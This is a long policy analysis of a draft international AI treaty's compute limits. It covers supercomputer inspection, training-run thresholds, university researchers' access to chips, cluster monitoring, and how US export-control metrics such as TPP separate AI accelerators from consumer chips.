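Officials could instead limit the precision of the chips' arithmetic, which Article VII allows as a way to tell AI from other work. They might leave FP64 available but disable a machine's 16-bit and 8-bit units. El Capitan would keep its full HPL speed, although programs that mix precisions would run more slowly. A machine with B300s would lose the units it needs to emulate FP64 and would become almost useless for many simulations. A precision limit therefore becomes less practical as science relies more on emulation.

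Nuclear weapons laboratories would be the hardest places to inspect. The United States would not let Chinese inspectors rerun El Capitan's weapons simulations, and China would presumably protect its own. To address this, the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues recognise that other countries might consider this unfair. Article VII also contains an unresolved conflict, because lighter inspection might not provide the assurance required to keep a machine switched on.

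As a compromise, sites that admit fewer inspectors could accept stricter limits on low-precision computing. El Capitan is well suited to this because its chips have strong FP64 hardware. Inspectors would still need a reliable way to check that nobody had turned the low-precision units back on.

### Could a scientific machine train a prohibited AI model?

Supercomputers can train large AI models, and Alps has already done so. In 2025 Swiss researchers used it to train Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

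6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than six times the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft would prohibit training. An unmonitored scientific exemption would therefore leave a serious gap in the prohibition, even though few chips would be exempt.

Benchmark speeds give a rough idea of how quickly a machine could reach the limit. Real training would usually be slower. The FP64 column shows what would happen if officials disabled all lower-precision arithmetic.

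| Machine | Time to 10^24 FLOP with mixed precision | Time with FP64 only |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 17 hours | 6.4 days |
| LineShine | 35 hours | 5.3 days |
| JUPITER | 35 hours | 11.6 days |
| CHIE-4 | 3.5 days | 85 days |

Limiting precision would give inspectors more time to notice a prohibited run, but the largest machines could still finish one in about a week. Inspectors would also need to monitor machines without accelerators, since LineShine, which has none, could reach the limit as fast as JUPITER.

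Scher and colleagues propose monitoring what the machines do. They argue that training a new model is much easier to detect than misusing an existing one. This is plausible for an open scientific centre, where inspectors could compare job records with electricity use and rerun suspicious programs. Electricity and network measurements alone would be less reliable, because a large simulation, like a training run, can occupy thousands of chips for days and exchange data constantly.

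Thorough monitoring is affordable because there are few large machines. Employing 20 full-time inspectors at each of the ten public machines, at $250,000 per inspector, would cost $50 million a year. Some AI training could also continue legally. The draft lets officials approve runs for purposes such as medical technology, and it does not restrict specialised research in areas such as climate modelling, as long as that research does not advance general AI abilities.

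## What would happen to university researchers and other small users?

An output cap would probably hurt small users more than national laboratories, because few small users have a government buying chips for them. Most need only a few accelerators, so a small reserved share of production could supply them. Without a reserved share, they would have to bid against AI companies. Researchers who mainly use ordinary servers could gain, since memory should become cheaper. MIRI's draft treaty would also affect universities that bought nothing new, because many university clusters already exceed the treaty's limit for unmonitored computing.

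### What academics have now

Academic AI researchers work with very little hardware. In a survey reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024), a typical respondent could use about four graphics processors (GPUs) at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. The survey, which Allen and Taufer cite in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026), covered only 50 researchers at 35 institutions, so the percentages are rough. Khandelwal and colleagues also calculated that four GPUs could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days, whereas its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days.

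Many universities also run shared clusters. Those in Australia had an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users in 2024, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). Most were A100s, but some universities still used V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

National computing systems have received far more requests than they could meet. Canada's system granted only 24 percent of the GPU time researchers asked for in its 2022 competition, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *2022 resource allocations competition results*. Requests had more than tripled in five years. The Canadian government has since committed C$83.6 million to expand the system between 2025 and 2028, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada.

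The main American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and AI models. Its pilot supported about 900 teams in two and a half years. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, according to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. The money pays for coordination, a website and user support rather than a large new machine.

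In August, NSF also announced $100 million for state and regional AI computing hubs. If the hubs spent all of it on H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, they could buy about 3,200, which would provide about a ten-thousandth of the AI computing power made in 2026. Another NSF programme, ACCESS, shares out time on national research computers, but its current funding ends in 2027.

The European Union had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories" by October 2025. These centres offer researchers, start-ups and small companies technical help and computing time, often on public supercomputers.

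Public schemes do not reach everyone equally. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group in the United States, made up 71 percent of users of the national systems between 2014 and 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time.

### How a cap would reach small users

Universities are already paying much more for computers. ICER, the research computing centre at Michigan State University, says prices rose two- to threefold in a year for GPUs and four- to fivefold for ordinary processors. Its next cluster will therefore be smaller, and research groups that don't pay for their own hardware should expect little extra capacity. In Canada, UBC Okanagan's *Rising Memory Costs and Supply Delays* warned departments that servers and storage would cost 20 to 40 percent more and that deliveries could take 12 to 26 weeks or longer.

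Suppliers may raise the price even after a buyer has signed an order. UC Riverside's *Computer Purchasing Reminder* (2026) told staff in June that suppliers could pass on price rises while an order was waiting to ship. In November, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that manufacturers were raising prices months after customers had signed contracts. One customer, the trading firm XTX Markets, sued Dell in Ireland. It had agreed a fixed price of $549 million and paid $5 million more to guarantee it, but Dell then asked for another $62 to $70 million, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drasztikus áremelés az AI-szerverek piacán* (2026). A university department would have less bargaining power than a customer of that size.

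These price rises come from a shortage of memory and strong demand for AI. An output cap would ease the memory shortage but make accelerators scarcer, so its effect on researchers would depend on what they buy. In the following example, the cap doubles accelerator prices and lowers DRAM prices by 21 percent, as in the earlier estimate for halving HBM production.

| | Ordinary server | GPU server |
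|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, share of cost before the cap | 0% | 70% |
| DRAM, share of cost before the cap | 50% | 10% |
| Change in the server's price | −10.5% | +68% |
| Servers affordable for every 100 before | 112 | 60 |

A historian searching a digital archive or an ecologist running statistical models might therefore be better off under a cap, but a chemist who trains neural networks would probably be worse off, unless gaming cards were good enough for the work and AI companies had not bought them all.

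A cap would also raise prices for researchers who rent chips from cloud companies. The rent for an hour on an accelerator depends on what other customers would pay, so it would rise even for chips the companies already own. If rent rose from $2.50 to $5 an hour, a $10,000 grant would buy 2,000 hours instead of 4,000. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) already describes public clouds as "prohibitively expensive" for leading research, though convenient for short bursts of work. *AI's Hunger for Memory Chips Is Forcing Scientists to Scale Back Research* cites a *Nature* report on a plant pathologist in eastern India who cut the number of crops in her studies because of cloud bills.

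Universities would also keep old hardware longer. About eight V100s can match one H100 on 16-bit arithmetic, but they use 2.4 kilowatts instead of 0.7. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running them constantly would add $2,200 a year to the electricity bill, which is tolerable when a new H100 costs $31,000 or more. Software is a bigger obstacle, because version 13 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, no longer supports the V100.

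Waits for shared machines could grow quickly if demand rose while a cap prevented expansion. In a simple model, jobs arrive at random and the machine runs one at a time:

average wait = average job length × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of time that the machine is busy. At 80 percent, the average wait is four times the length of a job, rising to nine times at 90 percent and 19 times at 95 percent. A real cluster runs many jobs at once, so waits are usually shorter, but they still rise steeply as the cluster fills.

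Less computing would not reduce useful research in proportion. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers on large AI models received more citations when their authors had more computing, but this correlation does not show that the hardware caused the difference. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) argues against such a simple link in research on language. Scarcity can also encourage better methods. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) argues that American export controls pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to develop more efficient models. But a biologist who needs a standard program to finish a drug study may not have time to develop a more efficient one.

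### Could governments reserve chips for small users?

A reserve for academics would use little of the world's output. If 100,000 research groups each had four accelerators and replaced them every five years, they would need 80,000 a year. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that is 0.6 percent of 2026 production. The share would rise to about 1.7 percent under a cap that allowed the world's chips to be replaced at an even rate, and to 15 percent under a cap that allowed replacement only of chips that had worn out.

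Bornstein and Bedi suggest that governments limit the computation companies use to run AI through tradable allowances. Efficient companies could sell the allowances they did not need, and Bornstein and Bedi expect academics and small companies to profit from such sales. Their plan does not limit chip production, but governments could issue similar allowances for buying chips.

The benefit to small users would depend heavily on how governments distributed the permits. One common method gives each user a fixed fraction of its past use. If that fraction were half, a laboratory with four GPUs would get permits for two, a company with 400,000 would get permits for 200,000, and a new laboratory would get none. Giving each researcher an equal number of permits would be more generous to small users, but a university short of money might sell them to an AI company and leave its researchers with none.

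### The limit of 16 H100-equivalents

Scher and colleagues chose MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters to fit two thresholds for training. A run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval, and one above 10^24 would be illegal. The time to reach either threshold is:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half of the H100's peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 16 chips do about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second and take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or about two years. Many researchers train in 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast.

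| Hardware | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 8-bit | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 16 H100s, 16-bit | 15 days | 4 years |
| 4 H100s, 16-bit | 59 days | 16 years |

An unmonitored laboratory could therefore break the approval rule within a week or two, but would need years of uninterrupted work to complete a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of unapproved runs because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and because inspectors would struggle to find clusters much smaller than 16 H100s.

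The drafters expect the limit to have little effect on hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. It could affect universities more, because the draft treats chips in the same building as one cluster, so five researchers with four H100s each would together exceed the limit. A cluster is also covered if its accelerators have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, however slow they are.

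| Accelerator | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 32 GB | 127 | 41 |
| A100, 80 GB | 51 | 17 |
| H100, 80 GB | 17 | 17 |
| B200, 180 GB | 8 | 8 |

The memory rule is meant to prevent groups of small clusters from training a large model together, but it would be especially strict for universities that keep old chips. Seventeen A100s would need monitoring even though their combined speed is only a third of the draft's speed limit. Fewer new chips would be enough to require monitoring, because a single standard server with eight B200s exceeds both the memory and speed limits.

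The limit might fall further. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible alternative, which a researcher with four B200s would exceed. They also cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, regulators would have to lower the limit from 16 to less than two H100-equivalents after two years to keep the same safety level. The draft would restrict AI research to avoid this, but those restrictions could harm academics who invent new training methods far more than a shortage of chips would.

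### Which scientific models would need permission?

Most everyday academic work is far below the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Adapting a language model with 70 billion parameters to a collection of 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than half a percent of the threshold. The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement.

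Several well-known scientific models are larger. The estimates below are based on either how long the chips ran, assuming 40 percent of peak speed, or six operations per parameter per token. The ESM3 figure comes from its developer.

| Model | Purpose | Training FLOP | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | 3 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| AIFS | European weather forecasts | 5 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
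| GraphCast | Weather forecasts | 9 × 10^21 | Probably no approval needed |
| Evo | DNA sequences | 1.3 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| xTrimoPGLM | Protein sequences | 6 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring |
| ESM3 | Protein design | 1.1 × 10^24 | Prohibited without an exception |
| Evo 2 | DNA sequences | 2.2 × 10^24 | Prohibited without an exception |

It can be hard to tell whether a training run near the 10^22 FLOP threshold exceeded it. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on 32 TPUs for about four weeks. That run exceeded the threshold only if the chips ran at more than 47 percent of their peak speed.

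A laboratory seeking approval for a run would have to show the treaty's technical body all its code and training data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The laboratory could use only methods on an approved list. Evo might have trouble meeting that rule, because it uses an unusual design, StripedHyena, instead of the transformer design behind most language models.

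Officials might readily make an exception for a model that predicts protein shapes. Evo 2 would be a harder case because it can generate DNA sequences, which could help people design either medicines or pathogens.

### Moving small clusters into shared centres

In their draft, Scher and colleagues suggest that owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger, monitored data centres. The owners would keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome, because cloud customers already use chips remotely.

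The main argument for shared centres is that inspectors could monitor ten regional centres much more easily than they could visit every campus. Allen and Taufer count 146 R1 universities in the United States. If each had five clusters above the limit, inspectors would have to monitor 730 sites in one country, about as many as the 700 nuclear facilities declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency worldwide.

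Governments could instead exempt small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider excluding data centres with few AI chips, but warn that a government could secretly link several sites to train one model, so inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small ones. They also favour concentrating AI computing in fewer countries, so that fewer governments need to accept monitoring.

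Sharing would also make better use of scarce chips. If 20 laboratories each have four GPUs that sit idle 70 percent of the time, an average of only 24 of the 80 GPUs are working. A shared centre that kept its GPUs busy 75 percent of the time could do the same work with 32. It could also lend one laboratory 16 GPUs for a few days, or give computing time to a college that could never afford its own GPUs. Hao and colleagues recommend shared, affordable computing for this reason, but they do not propose a treaty.

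Privacy would be the most serious problem for some users. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to another site, and inspectors who rerun a program to check it need the same data as the researchers. The draft requires supervised access and bans inspectors from removing data, but patients might still object to foreign officials seeing their scans.

A centre could reduce this intrusion by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups with fast internal links but very slow external ones, which inspectors could check without reading any code. A group of no more than 16 H100-equivalents would be no faster at prohibited training than an unmonitored laboratory. Training a 70-billion-parameter model across two groups by the simplest method would require sending about 140 GB at each step, which would take 19 minutes at one gigabit per second.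 More efficient methods exchange data less often, so the limit would not fully prevent prohibited training. The limit would also slow honest users, since a hospital would need almost five days to upload 50 terabytes of scans at that speed.

Shared centres could add other delays. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to move or declare all covered clusters, which could interrupt experiments for months if the centres were not ready. They also want to keep AI chips apart from ordinary computers where possible. University clusters usually mix the two, because researchers prepare data on ordinary processors before passing it to GPUs. Separating them would require more data copying, and Scher and colleagues concede that this rule may not be worth the inconvenience.

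Teaching often gets less computing time than research when students and researchers share machines. Experts quoted in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) say researchers use most of the capacity at university computing centres, and that free online services cannot support advanced projects. A class of 40 students who each need ten GPU-hours uses only 400 GPU-hours in total, but if they all work in the two days before a deadline, they need at least nine GPUs running almost constantly. A centre would have to reserve capacity for such peaks.

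Students who never use GPUs can struggle later at work. In *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), a junior developer describes missing a deadline because they lacked practical experience with GPUs. Remote access to a shared centre could help students like this, whose universities cannot buy GPUs with or without a cap. It would help less with research on computer hardware, networks or security, because the centre is unlikely to let users replace its system software or measure the power use of individual chips.

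Researchers' freedom to choose their own projects would depend on who ran the computing centres. A laboratory with its own machine can try an unpopular idea without asking anyone, but one that relies on a centre has to compete with other applicants. Allen and Taufer worry that universities already follow a few national priorities because those attract funding. A centre could support unusual work by automatically giving every researcher a small allocation, much as ACCESS quickly approves small requests for first projects. Researchers in poor countries would have less secure access, because their nearest centre might be abroad and another government could cut them off.

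## Can a chip's specifications show that it is for civilian use?

Specifications can show that the processor in a phone or an ordinary laptop is not an AI accelerator. They are much less reliable for top gaming cards, large server processors and supercomputer chips, which overlap with accelerators on most measures. Any limit governments chose would either exempt some chips that are useful for AI or count some that civilians need.

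No government has used specifications to exempt civilian chips from a production cap. The closest precedent is the US export rules, which since 2022 have used performance limits to decide which chips need a licence to be sold to China.

### How the US limits have changed

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted chips that reached both of two thresholds: a score of 4,800 on an early version of total processing performance (TPP), and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) on links to other chips. Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s.

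The bureau also created a much lower tier, starting at 8 trillion operations per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Recent phones far exceed that threshold, but the tier's restrictions apply only to exports to a few countries.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some chips not covered by its limits could train AI almost as well as those that were covered. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link-speed limit with one on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimetres. The bureau told a commenter that it had kept link speed in the main entry, but the legal text of that entry contains only TPP and density, while link speed remains in the lower tier.

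| Date | Chips affected | Hardware limits |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Main tier | Score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s |
| October 2023 | Strict tier | TPP of 4,800, or TPP of 1,600 with a density of 5.92 |
| October 2023 | Lighter tier | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 |
| October 2023 | Chips not for data centres | Exempt below a TPP of 4,800 |
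| January 2026 | Chips that China may be allowed to buy | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s |

The exemption in the fourth row is the closest the rules come to a civilian exemption. It covers chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", and the bureau added it so that the new limits would not affect a growing number of consumer chips. A consumer chip that scored 4,800 or more could still be exported to China under the 2023 rule if the exporter notified the bureau and officials did not object within 25 days.

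The Bureau of Industry and Security also considered what the finished product was for. It did not mean to control telecom equipment, and it did not class DNA sequencing machines as general-purpose computers. But it refused a commenter's request to exempt civilian computers containing a single controlled chip, because buyers could use such computers to evade the controls.

Later rules extended the system to memory and chip factories. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) began to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself. A government notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, describes an exception for some less advanced types. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) then required manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted data-centre chip. A manufacturer could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the packaged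 chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

In January 2026 the US government made it easier to sell some accelerators to China and raised tariffs on chips defined by the same limits, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly covers remote access to chips in foreign data centres. It also leaves manufacturers fewer ways to rebut the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

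### How ordinary chips score

The US rules calculate TPP from the highest speed that a manufacturer advertises, but they exclude gains from sparsity, a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second for its top gaming card, the RTX 5090. That figure is for 4-bit numbers, and sparsity doubles it, so the score is:

TPP = 3,352 / 2 × 4 = 6,704

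The table applies the same method to other chips, using the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | Main use | Speed without sparsity (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | AI data centres | 989 (16-bit) | 15,824 | 100% |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | Workstations | 2,000 (4-bit) | 8,000 | 51% |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | Ordinary servers | 839 (8-bit) | 6,711 | 42% |
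| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Gaming | 1,676 (4-bit) | 6,704 | 42% |
| Nvidia Thor | Cars and robots | 1,035 (4-bit) | 4,140 | 26% |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | Gaming | 900 (4-bit) | 3,600 | 23% |
| Nvidia Orin | Cars and robots | 138 (8-bit) | 1,100 | 7% |
| Apple A17 Pro | Phones | 35 (8-bit), plus graphics | About 350 | 2% |

The phone processor's TPP is far below every TPP limit in the main entry. Orin, which Nvidia introduced before Thor, is also below 1,600. The RTX 5080 has a density of 9.5, so it would be in the strict tier if Nvidia sold it for data centres, but it is exempt as a gaming card. The RTX 5090, also a gaming card, is above the exemption's limit, and Thor is only 14 percent below it.

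Intel's Xeon is the hardest case. Intel designs it for data centres, so the consumer exemption doesn't apply, but banks, hospitals and websites also run on data-centre processors. *A Growing Yard*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that US officials probably never meant to control such processors. They came within reach of the limits because designers added matrix-multiplication units, and some cloud companies now use the processors to run AI models. After examining more than 900 AI chip products, the centre found 13 Intel server processors that appeared to need at least an expedited licence.

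Manufacturers rarely publish the relevant speed for these processors, so the centre calculates it:

TPP = operations per core per cycle × cores × clock speed in GHz / 1,000 × bit length

The Xeon 6980P has 128 cores, each capable of 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. At 3.2 GHz, the highest speed all its cores can reach together, it scores 6,711. At its base speed of 2 GHz it scores 4,194, which is below the 4,800 limit. The rules require the theoretical maximum, but CSET found that the bureau had not said which clock speed to use. An international cap would have to specify such details in advance, or two inspectors could classify the same processor differently.

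### How much faster is an H100 than a consumer chip?

In its case for regulating AI chips, MIRI compared an H100 with consumer central processors (CPUs). A reader objected in an online discussion that MIRI should have used gaming graphics cards for the comparison, because the limits would affect those cards first. The reader also doubted that an H100 was thousands of times better than a gaming card.

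A contributor to MIRI's text largely agreed, writing that the gap with the best consumer graphics cards "probably isn't even 10x". The contributor expected the treaty to control some desktop cards that Nvidia markets for AI, but defended the comparison with ordinary computers because banning the fastest gaming cards would be a much smaller loss than banning laptops. The contributor roughly estimated that an H100 is 3 to 300 times better than most consumer laptops at AI tasks.

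The TPP scores support the contributor's claim about graphics cards. An H100 scores 2.4 times as high as an RTX 5090 and 4.4 times as high as an RTX 5080. The gap with CPUs is much larger but depends on the model. A fast 16-core desktop processor scores about 160, a hundredth of the H100's score. An old four-core laptop processor scores about 12, so an H100 scores about 1,300 times as high.

Another participant in the discussion put both the H100 and the RTX 5080, a $1,000 gaming card, at about 50 trillion operations per second, but acknowledged that this left out the H100's advantage in low-precision arithmetic. The figure is roughly right for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which AI developers now use much less. A limit based on 32-bit speed would therefore treat the two chips as nearly equal.

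Price is not a safe guide either. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999, a twentieth of the $40,000 that Astral Codex Ten gives as the price of an H100, and it has more than two-fifths of the H100's TPP. Astral Codex Ten says that a device cheaper than an H100 cannot contain that type of chip, which is true of the H100 itself but not of every powerful chip.

### What other measurements add

TPP measures arithmetic speed only. The table compares five chips on the other properties that a rule could use.

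| Measure | H100 | A100, 40 GB | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX 5090 | Apple A17 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP per square millimetre | 19 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 1,555 | 1,792 | 1,792 | 51 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 40 | 96 | 32 | 8 |
| HBM | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Link speed (GB/s) | 900 | 600 | 128 | 128 | – |
| 16-bit speed divided by FP64 speed | 15 | 16 | 256 | 256 | – |

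The US government added a limit on performance density to stop Chinese companies from buying many small data-centre chips instead of a few large ones. If a designer cut an A100 in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.0, so it would remain in the strict tier. Quarters would fall outside that tier because each would have a TPP of only 1,248, which is too low for the density limit to apply.

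Density is a poor indicator of civilian use, because newer manufacturing processes make every kind of chip denser. The phone processor in the table exceeds the lighter tier's density limit of 3.2 and is exempt only because its total score is low. A designer can also lower a chip's density by making the chip larger than necessary.

**Memory bandwidth.** When an AI model writes text for one user, the chip has to read almost the whole model from memory for each token, or piece of text. The highest possible speed is roughly:

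tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the model

With a 25 GB model, an H100 could generate 134 tokens per second and an RTX 5090 could generate 72. Nvidia designed its H20 to stay within US export limits, and it has only 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). But the H20 reads memory at 4,000 GB/s, so it could generate 160 tokens per second with the same model. A rule based on TPP alone would still classify it as a weak chip.

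An H100 has about twice the memory bandwidth of current gaming cards, but the RTX 5090 has more bandwidth than the 40 GB version of the A100, an older accelerator. Any bandwidth limit high enough to exempt the RTX 5090 would therefore exempt that A100 too.

**Memory capacity.** A chip with too little memory cannot hold a large model by itself. Memory capacity is the clearest difference between the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000, which are otherwise very similar. But the Thor module for robots and some expensive laptops have 128 GB, more than an H100. Their memory is much slower than the H100's, so a capacity limit works better when combined with a bandwidth limit.

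An inspector can see stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in an opened chip package, and almost no consumer product contains them. The 2023 US rule directed chip factories to investigate orders for certain customers if a chip would have both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The transistor count alone would not distinguish AI chips from consumer chips, since Apple's M3 Max laptop chip has 92 billion transistors and an H100 has 80 billion.

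Some AI chips have no HBM. Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre accelerator with a TPP of about 5,900, uses the same graphics memory as gaming cards. CSET notes that server CPUs rarely use HBM either, and recommends a separate warning sign for them. An HBM rule would also count some chips that are not mainly for AI, including the processors in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer and some network routers. AMD sold a gaming card with HBM, the Radeon VII, in 2019.

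An H100's links to other chips are seven times as fast as an RTX 5090's, a much wider gap than in TPP or memory bandwidth. But fast links matter mainly for training, so a limit based on link speed would not count chips that run trained models alone or in small groups. Chip designers can also reduce link speed while leaving the arithmetic units unchanged.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for ideas on exempting chips whose links made large-scale training impractical. It gave the example of a group of up to 256 accelerators that could send or receive no more than 1 GB/s outside the group. Such a group could still exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 256 H100s would reach that limit in about 114 days.

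A chip that is unusually good at 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) is probably intended for science, but it may also be good at AI. The H100 AI chip has strong FP64 units, and AMD advertises the technology in the El Capitan supercomputer's MI300A chip for both scientific and AI work. Weak FP64 performance doesn't identify an AI chip either, because gaming cards are also weak at FP64. A scientific exemption would therefore need an upper limit on low-precision speed as well as a minimum share of FP64.

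The US rules use FP64 performance to restrict supercomputers, not to exempt them. They define a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops in FP64, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s could reach the FP64 threshold, and in 2023 the bureau asked whether commercial data centres would increasingly meet the definition.

Combining the measures would sort most products correctly. A rule could exempt every chip with a TPP below 1,600. It could also exempt chips with a TPP from 1,600 to 7,000 if they had no HBM, no more than 32 GB of memory and links no faster than 150 GB/s. Phones, laptops with modest graphics and both gaming cards would be exempt, while the H100, A100, L40S and RTX PRO 6000 would count against the cap. Thor and the Xeon would count too, so carmakers and ordinary data centres would still need an exemption based on use.

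### Can a laboratory check the figures?

US officials used to rely mainly on what manufacturers published. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added independent tests for accelerators that companies want to export to China. The rule took effect on 15 January 2026 and covers chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900, just under the limit of 21,000.

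Before each shipment, a laboratory located and headquartered in the United States must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and the amount of memory in the package. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The rule defines memory bandwidth to include both HBM and graphics memory, so a designer cannot avoid the limit by changing the type of memory.

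The laboratory can test a sample instead of every chip. If a share p of the chips have false specifications and the laboratory tests n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of the chips are faster than declared, a random sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance. This is reassuring for large shipments of identical chips, because a manufacturer would gain little by mislabelling only a few.

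Speed is harder to test than memory capacity, because TPP is a theoretical maximum that real programs do not reach. If a test program reaches 80 percent of a chip's peak and scores 4,000, the chip's true TPP is 5,000, which is above the consumer limit. The laboratory would also need to check the number of arithmetic units and their clock speed. A test before sale cannot rule out software later switching on disabled units.

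The 2026 rule also includes a small quota. The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half of the total that the company has shipped to customers in the United States. This is an example of a limit on total performance instead of the number of chips, though it covers one company's product at a time and applies to exports, not production.

### Why fixed limits age

Gaming cards have improved so quickly that a limit set for data-centre chips now affects them. The table shows the TPP of Nvidia's leading gaming card in four generations.

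| Card | Year | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 2018 | 1,700 |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 2,300 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 5,300 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 6,700 |

In September 2020 the top gaming card had less than half the score at which the US later ended its consumer exemption. By October 2022, the month of the first controls, Nvidia was selling one that exceeded it. Between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090, scores rose by about 28 percent a year. If other chips improved at that rate, the time before they reached a fixed limit would be:

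years = ln(limit / present TPP) / ln(1.28)

Thor's successors would pass 4,800 in about seven months, and cards in the RTX 5080's class would pass it in just over a year. Phones would reach 1,600 in about six years and 4,800 in more than ten. These dates are only illustrative because new models arrive every few years, but mid-range gaming cards and car processors would reach the limit long before phones.

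CSET expects a growing share of CPUs to exceed the US limits for the same reason. Limits on training can also become outdated. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the European Union applies extra duties to AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months. The law allows officials to change the threshold but gives no formula for doing so.

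Raising the performance limit below which chips are exempt from a production cap would help consumers but could make the cap less effective. Suppose the limit rises by 28 percent a year to keep pace with gaming cards, while AI methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. After two years, an exempt chip could be 1.6 times as fast and each operation would achieve nine times as much, so the chip would be about 15 times as useful for AI as one at today's limit. Keeping the limit fixed would reduce that to nine times but would bring more ordinary products under the cap.

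### Limits that move

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, said they should evolve with technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The most detailed proposal for updating them automatically is a letter to the US commerce secretary from John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025).

Moolenaar proposed a "rolling technical threshold" for exports. The United States would sell China chips no more than slightly better than the best ones China could make in commercially useful numbers. Officials would compare chips by TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth, and reset the limits each year based on an intelligence assessment of Chinese production. A second limit would hold China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of America's, so that Chinese companies could not make up for weaker chips by buying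 more.

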